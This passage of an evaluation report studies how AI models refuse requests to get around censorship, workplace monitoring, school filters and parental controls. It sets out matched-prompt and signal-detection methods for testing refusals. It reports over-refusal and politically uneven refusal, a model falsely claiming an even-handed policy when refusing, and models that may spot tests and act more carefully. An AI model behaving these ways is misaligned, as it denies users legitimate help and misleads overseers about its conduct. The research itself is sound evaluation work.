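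The models refused 34% of these requests about the first group and 14% about the second. Some of them drove most of the difference:

| Model | Refused, repressive governments | Refused, permissive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. When it refused, it sometimes claimed that it didn't produce such material about any political leader. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal isn't reliable, but it can still mislead users, who might reasonably conclude that the company has an even-handed policy.

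The study doesn't show why the models behave this way. Board member Nicolas Suzor writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Speech laws can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten despite its strong protection of free speech. The two Claude models were especially reluctant to criticise its leaders. The gap between the two groups also disappeared when the researchers asked for opinions or for material that referred to violence. The researchers chose the ten places by hand, so the result may not hold for every repressive government.

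The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where a flyer against the Saudi government is legal, so the requests didn't involve evading any rule that applied to the user. If anything, this makes the refusals harder to justify than those in the *Blind Refusal* experiment. But whether a model writes the flyer may not predict whether it will explain how to get past a firewall. Still, the study gives developers a reason to check whether the journalist gets a worse answer when she names China than when she names Chile.

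*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It tested ten models on political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign or fictional place. Whether a request could help people act together mattered more than whether it criticised the government, and these models were cautious even about requests involving peaceful pro-government rallies. This may help explain why most models in the Oversight Board's study refused flyers more often than poems, although many of those models are American. It also suggests that someone living under censorship could be more likely to get help reaching a banned newspaper than a banned protest group, though Liu and colleagues didn't test requests for evasion in that form.

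They also found that in Chinese, the models' responses shifted from refusal towards deflection, so a count of outright refusals would make them look more open than they are. Language affects American models too. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in which ChatGPT said in English that China isn't generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The Oversight Board used only English, and the published examples from the *Blind Refusal* experiment are also in English. Journalists behind a national firewall will often write in their own language, so both sets of results are a poor guide to the answers they would get.

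## How to test whether a model is consistent

A model is consistent if it treats cases the same way when they are alike in the relevant respects and differently when they are not. Claude Sonnet 4 was willing to write protest flyers against King Charles but not Xi Jinping, which is inconsistent only if no difference between the two requests should matter. If a model helps the journalist in Case D when she asks how to "get around" the firewall but refuses when she asks how to "bypass" it, it is inconsistent. It is also inconsistent if it refuses her exactly as it refuses the man who wants to remove a court-ordered tag.

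Researchers can test whether a model is consistent without first agreeing on the right answers. If two requests differ only in one word and get opposite answers, at least one answer is probably wrong. Even if either answer would be acceptable, the model is treating two users differently for no reason. A consistent model can still be wrong, however. For example, a model that always sides with employers might refuse to help staff hide union messages, whichever company they name and however they phrase the request, and be wrong every time.

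### Matched prompts

Testers usually write matched prompts that differ in only one factor. The answer shouldn't change with the wording or a country's name alone, but it may change with the rule's legitimacy, the likely harm or the user's age. For example, a model that gives a nine-year-old and a 17-year-old the same advice about a monitoring app has probably failed to account for an important difference in age.

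Varying the country name in a prompt is an awkward test of consistency because the name also implies which laws and penalties apply. If a user says she is in Russia, warning her about having a VPN on her phone is a reasonable precaution and doesn't show that the model is inconsistent. To test the effect of the name alone, testers have to state the law and the penalty in the prompt and keep both the same for every country.

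*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for questions about war crimes and other violations of international law. In each of its 5,600 pairs of prompts, two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and victim while every other fact stayed the same. Some pairs used invented countries, to measure how much a model's answers vary when it can't have an opinion about either side. All seven models treated real countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented or uncontroversial ones. Some of the unevenness came from models refusing the task for only one of the two countries.

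Rewording just the opening sentence also changed the answers substantially, though less than swapping the countries did. Researchers who test country names therefore need to test rewordings too, or they may mistake ordinary variation for political bias.

Rewording a risky request can also change whether a model answers safely. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks, each written in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions, with four paraphrases of each ambiguous version. On average across 20 models, about 25% of the sets of paraphrases got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. Average safety scores can hide inconsistency. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe across all three versions of the same task.

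### A test with 480 responses

Nobody seems to have published a matched test of requests to evade controls that covers all four kinds of controlling party. A small test could combine the four controlling parties with three levels of legitimacy, two levels of harm and two wordings, for a total of 48 prompts. Ten responses to each prompt would give 480 responses per model.

Here, a rule is legitimate to the extent that people ought to obey it, whatever the reason. Each row of the table keeps the same control and changes one fact about it.

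| Control | Legitimate | Debatable | Illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's software reads staff messages | It checks messages to clients, as financial rules require | It checks all work messages, under a vague policy | It looks for union organisers |
| A school's filter blocks a site | The site spreads malware | The site is a games forum, blocked even at lunch | The site is a suicide helpline |
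| A parent's app reads a 15-year-old's messages | An adult stranger has been writing to her | The parent gives no reason | A violent father wants to stop her getting help |
| A state blocks a web page | A court found that it names a protected witness | It belongs to a hostile state's broadcaster | It criticises the president |

In the low-harm version, the user says the workaround affects only her device. In the high-harm version, she says it would also switch off a protection other people rely on, such as the malware scanner on a shared network. One wording is casual and the other is formal. Every prompt should ask for the same kind of help, because a model might reasonably explain how to keep a message private but refuse to help disable an app.

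A consistent model would give the same answer to both wordings. It would help more when the rule is less legitimate, and less when the harm is greater. For the debatable rules, the test only checks whether the answer changes with the wording, so it doesn't need to assume which answer is right. It can therefore include the disputes that Pattison and colleagues had to leave out.

Legitimacy and harm are hard to separate completely. Getting past the block on the witness's name endangers the witness, even if the workaround affects only the user's own device. Before using the prompts, researchers should ask people to rate the harm in each one. Adding a second age for the user would double the test to 96 prompts.

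Ten responses per prompt are worth collecting because a model's word choice is partly random. *The Instability of Safety* found that testing with a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses for a benchmark and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Researchers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which Pattison and colleagues set to zero. But Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to get less variable results, since it changes the behaviour under study. A test of what users experience should use the same settings that users get.

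### Counting changed answers

The 48 prompts form 24 pairs, and the two prompts in each pair differ only in wording. For each prompt, researchers can record whether most of the ten responses give full help. The rate of changed answers is the share of the 24 pairs in which the two prompts get different results.

If six of the 24 pairs change, the rate is 25%. The standard error for a rate r measured on n pairs is √(r(1 − r)/n), so here it is √(0.25 × 0.75/24), or about 8.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. That is enough to show that wording matters, but not to rank two similar models. Each controlling party has only six pairs, so the test can't show whether a model is less consistent about schools than about parents.

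The ten responses to each prompt should not be treated as ten separate pieces of evidence, because ten responses to one story about a union provide little information about how the model responds to other stories. Using n = 240 in the formula would cut the standard error to 2.8 points and make the result look about three times as precise as it is. Miller found the same problem in real benchmarks with related questions, where the correct standard error was up to three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

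Adding stories helps much more than adding responses. To measure a rate of 25% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 290 pairs. If they compare two models, they should give both the same prompts and analyse the difference on each prompt, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard stories.

Majority answers also don't show how much results vary between individual users, who usually see only one response. Suppose a model helps in eight of ten responses to the casual wording and three of ten to the formal one. Two users who send different wordings would get different results 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). But results also vary when the wording is the same. Among all possible pairs of the ten responses, 36% differ for the casual wording and 47% for the formal one, or 41% on average. The change in wording therefore adds 21 points to the disagreement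 expected from chance alone.

### Grading partial help

If researchers sort responses only into full help and everything else, they count a useful but incomplete explanation the same as a one-line refusal. A better scale might give 0 for a hard refusal, 1 for sympathy or a referral to official channels, 2 for information that gets the user part of the way, and 3 for full help. Researchers could then report the average change in score between two wordings of a request and the share of pairs whose scores differ by two or more points.

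Testers should record clarifying questions separately from refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that evaluations often count a clarifying question as a refusal.

A test should score harm separately, because a vague answer can still be unsafe. In Uppaal and colleagues' test, graders judged 58% of general, high-level answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Only 19% were unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with it in detail. The requests included weapons and hacking, so the percentages may not apply to a question about a web filter. Still, the result suggests that helping a student ask for different proctoring settings is safer than explaining in general terms how proctoring can fail.

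### Why a raw gap misleads

One way to measure whether a model distinguishes good rules from bad ones is to subtract its rate of help in control cases from its rate for defeated rules. In the *Blind Refusal* experiment, this gap was 24.5 points for Grok 4, compared with about 20 for all models pooled, but Grok 4 also helped in a third of the control cases.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures separately how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how willing they are to say yes. Suppose a model scores each request by how strong the case for helping is, and helps whenever the score passes a threshold. The scores for defeated rules and for control cases form two overlapping bell curves. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. A more permissive model has a lower threshold, so it helps more often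 in both kinds of case, but its d′ is unchanged.

The calculation uses z-scores. The z-score of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, so 50% has a z-score of 0 and lower percentages have negative ones. Then:

d′ = z(rate of help for defeated rules) − z(rate of help in control cases)

- For Grok 4, z(58.0%) is 0.20 and z(33.5%) is −0.43, so d′ is about 0.63.
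- For all models pooled, z(24.6%) is −0.69 and z(4.2%) is −1.73, so d′ is about 1.04.

Grok 4 therefore distinguishes the two kinds of rule less well than the pool does, although its gap in percentage points is larger. A percentage point near 0% represents a larger difference on the bell curve than one near 50%, because the curve is lower at its ends.

Pattison and colleagues don't report d′, so the values here and in the table are this report's calculations from their percentages. The last column gives the threshold, c, which is minus half the sum of the two z-scores. A higher c means a model is more reluctant to help.

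| Model | Gap in points | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 24.5 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0 | 1.49 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.9 | 1.74 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 9.7 | 1.53 | 2.06 |
| All models pooled | about 20 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

GPT-5.4 has by far the smallest gap in the table, but its d′ is close to Gemini's. It may recognise defeated rules about as well as Gemini does, but help only when the case for doing so is much stronger. However, its d′ is very uncertain. If GPT-5.4 had helped in one of the 209 control cases, its d′ would have fallen from 1.53 to 1.15. It helped in none, and the z-score of 0% is infinite, so the calculation uses the correction from *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which adds 0.5 to each count of helpful replies and 1 to each total.

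The margin of error is about ±0.2 for Grok 4 and ±0.3 for Gemini, so the difference between those two is real. The differences among the other models are too small to rank them. Combining models with very different thresholds lowers d′, so most of the individual models in the table score well above the pool.

The same calculation gives a pooled d′ of about 1.2 for requests that needed no dangerous knowledge and about 0.7 for those that did. This difference, which the raw rates don't show, suggests that dangerous knowledge makes models worse at telling good rules from bad ones, in addition to making them more cautious.

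Signal detection theory fits language models only approximately. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that more of the texts were AI-written moved the threshold, as it should, but also changed d′ by 0.14 on average. Small differences in d′ therefore don't mean much.

Separating the two measures matters when a developer tries to fix a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, which are instructions written by an operator. All 13 were more inclined to refuse when told to prioritize refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritize answering, but the instructions had much smaller and less consistent effects on d′. If an operator tells a school chatbot to be careful, it will probably refuse more requests, including those from pupils who need a helpline, without getting better at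 judging which to refuse. New versions of a model can follow the same pattern. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether AI agents can recognize when not to act, and found that a newer DeepSeek model was more inclined to act than the older one but hardly better at telling when it should. GPT-5.5, however, was better at this than GPT-5.4.

### Four published evaluations

Developers and researchers have built large tests of whether models follow published rules or respond to context. None of the four described here was designed to test how models handle evasion requests, and only *CASE-Bench* uses matched prompts as its main method.

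*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of its models against the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec, each with a note on what compliance would mean in that case. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, then scores the tested model's reply from 1 to 7. It scores each reply five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

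The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and most are simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution view" and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. It also can't detect faults in areas the Spec doesn't cover. The Spec has almost nothing on private rules, so GPT-5.4's score of 87% doesn't rule out that it refuses nine in ten requests to evade defeated rules.

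Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for weak points in the rules models are given. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered, and a grader scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The spread of scores showed where the models disagreed.

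They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five models' answers failed in 9.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. Five different answers can all fail because the rules sometimes conflict. In one example, helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions. A request to evade a control often creates the same conflict, so developers could run the 48 prompts on several models and use the disagreements to find where their own documents need another example.

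*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a developer's model follows that developer's rules, using another copy of the model as the judge. The paper calls this three-way consistency, because the document, the model's behaviour and the model's judgment should all agree. With 20 prompts for each rule, Anthropic scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. The scores don't rank the companies fairly, since each model was tested on different rules. Anthropic's rules came from its 2023 constitution, which has since been replaced, and Google's came from Sparrow, a 2022 research project.

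*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is the evaluation closest to a test of evasion, because it changes the context and keeps the request the same. It paired 450 harmful-looking requests with one context meant to make an answer safe and another meant to make it unsafe. People's judgments changed significantly with the context. Models often failed to match those judgments. Commercial models did so particularly in the safe contexts, which suggests that they were too cautious. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which are now old models.

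*CASE-Bench* asked models to judge whether answering a request would be safe, but a model's judgment can differ from its behavior. Uppaal and colleagues found that models sometimes gave an unsafe answer to a request and later said the request called for limits.

### Who decides which differences matter

Every matched test depends on the tester's view of which differences are relevant. A tester who thinks the law settles everything will call a model inconsistent for helping users evade a lawful but illegitimate block, while a tester who thinks legitimacy matters more will say the same model shows good judgment. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* argues that a safe answer may depend on who the user is, so a change in the user's profile may also be relevant.

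OpenAI says that explicit rules reduce variation across similar prompts, and that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make. That is a reason for developers to publish the factors their models should respond to, so that outsiders can test the models against them. Independent testers should publish their own list before they see any results, and report contested factors separately. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a spelling mistake shouldn't affect whether a teenager gets help, but people will disagree about whether being 17 rather than 16 should.

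Human judgments are a useful check, but a majority can be wrong, and participants in online studies may know little about living under censorship. *CASE-Bench* had about 21 people judge each item, and an 11 to 10 vote produces the same majority label as a unanimous one. The released data include the individual votes, so researchers can give less weight to close votes. A study of evasion should show each person only one version of a request, because someone who sees both will notice what changed and may try to look consistent.

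### Errors by the grader

An AI grader's mistakes can make a consistent model look inconsistent. If a grader mislabels 5% of replies at random, it will mislabel exactly one reply in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs, and a perfectly consistent model will appear to change its answer in those pairs. Researchers can estimate the grader's error rate by having people regrade a sample. They can also run the same wording twice and compare the replies as they would for two different wordings, which shows how much change to expect from chance and grading errors together.

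Some grading errors are systematic. Ahmed and colleagues' graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule they applied allowed only generic advice in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues used three AI graders. One flagged 48% of replies as breaking or possibly breaking the Model Spec, while the other two flagged about 36%. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A grader could also be biased about particular countries or employers. Abboud and colleagues checked for country bias by hiding the countries' names from the grader, which made little difference to the scores.

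### Longer conversations and models that recognise tests

Most of these tests use a single message, but real users reply. A model that asks the employee why she wants to hide her messages might help once she mentions the union. To test this, researchers need a simulated user who has a fixed set of facts and reveals them only when asked, and they should grade the model's final response. They can also compare how the model answers a user who explains everything at once and one who gives the same facts over four messages. The final answers should be the same, unless the slow disclosure suggests that the user is inventing the story as she goes.

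Persistence needs testing too. If a model refuses twice and gives in the third time, with no new facts, it rewards people for nagging.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. Written scenarios tend to be tidier than real messages and to mention exactly the facts that matter. Uppaal and colleagues warn that synthetic prompts may not reflect real requests, even though their annotators thought 93% of the study's prompts sounded human. Matched prompts don't solve this problem, because a model that detected a test in both wordings could answer them identically and still treat real users differently.

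Researchers can compare results on the test prompts with results on real requests, used with permission and with names removed, or they can add typos and irrelevant complaints like those in real requests to the test prompts. If a model helps the employee when the prompt is tidy but not when it is messy, it may have recognised the test, or it may just handle messy writing badly. Either way, the tidy prompt overstates the help that real employees get. Researchers should also keep some of the prompts secret, as Hall wants to do with new scenarios.
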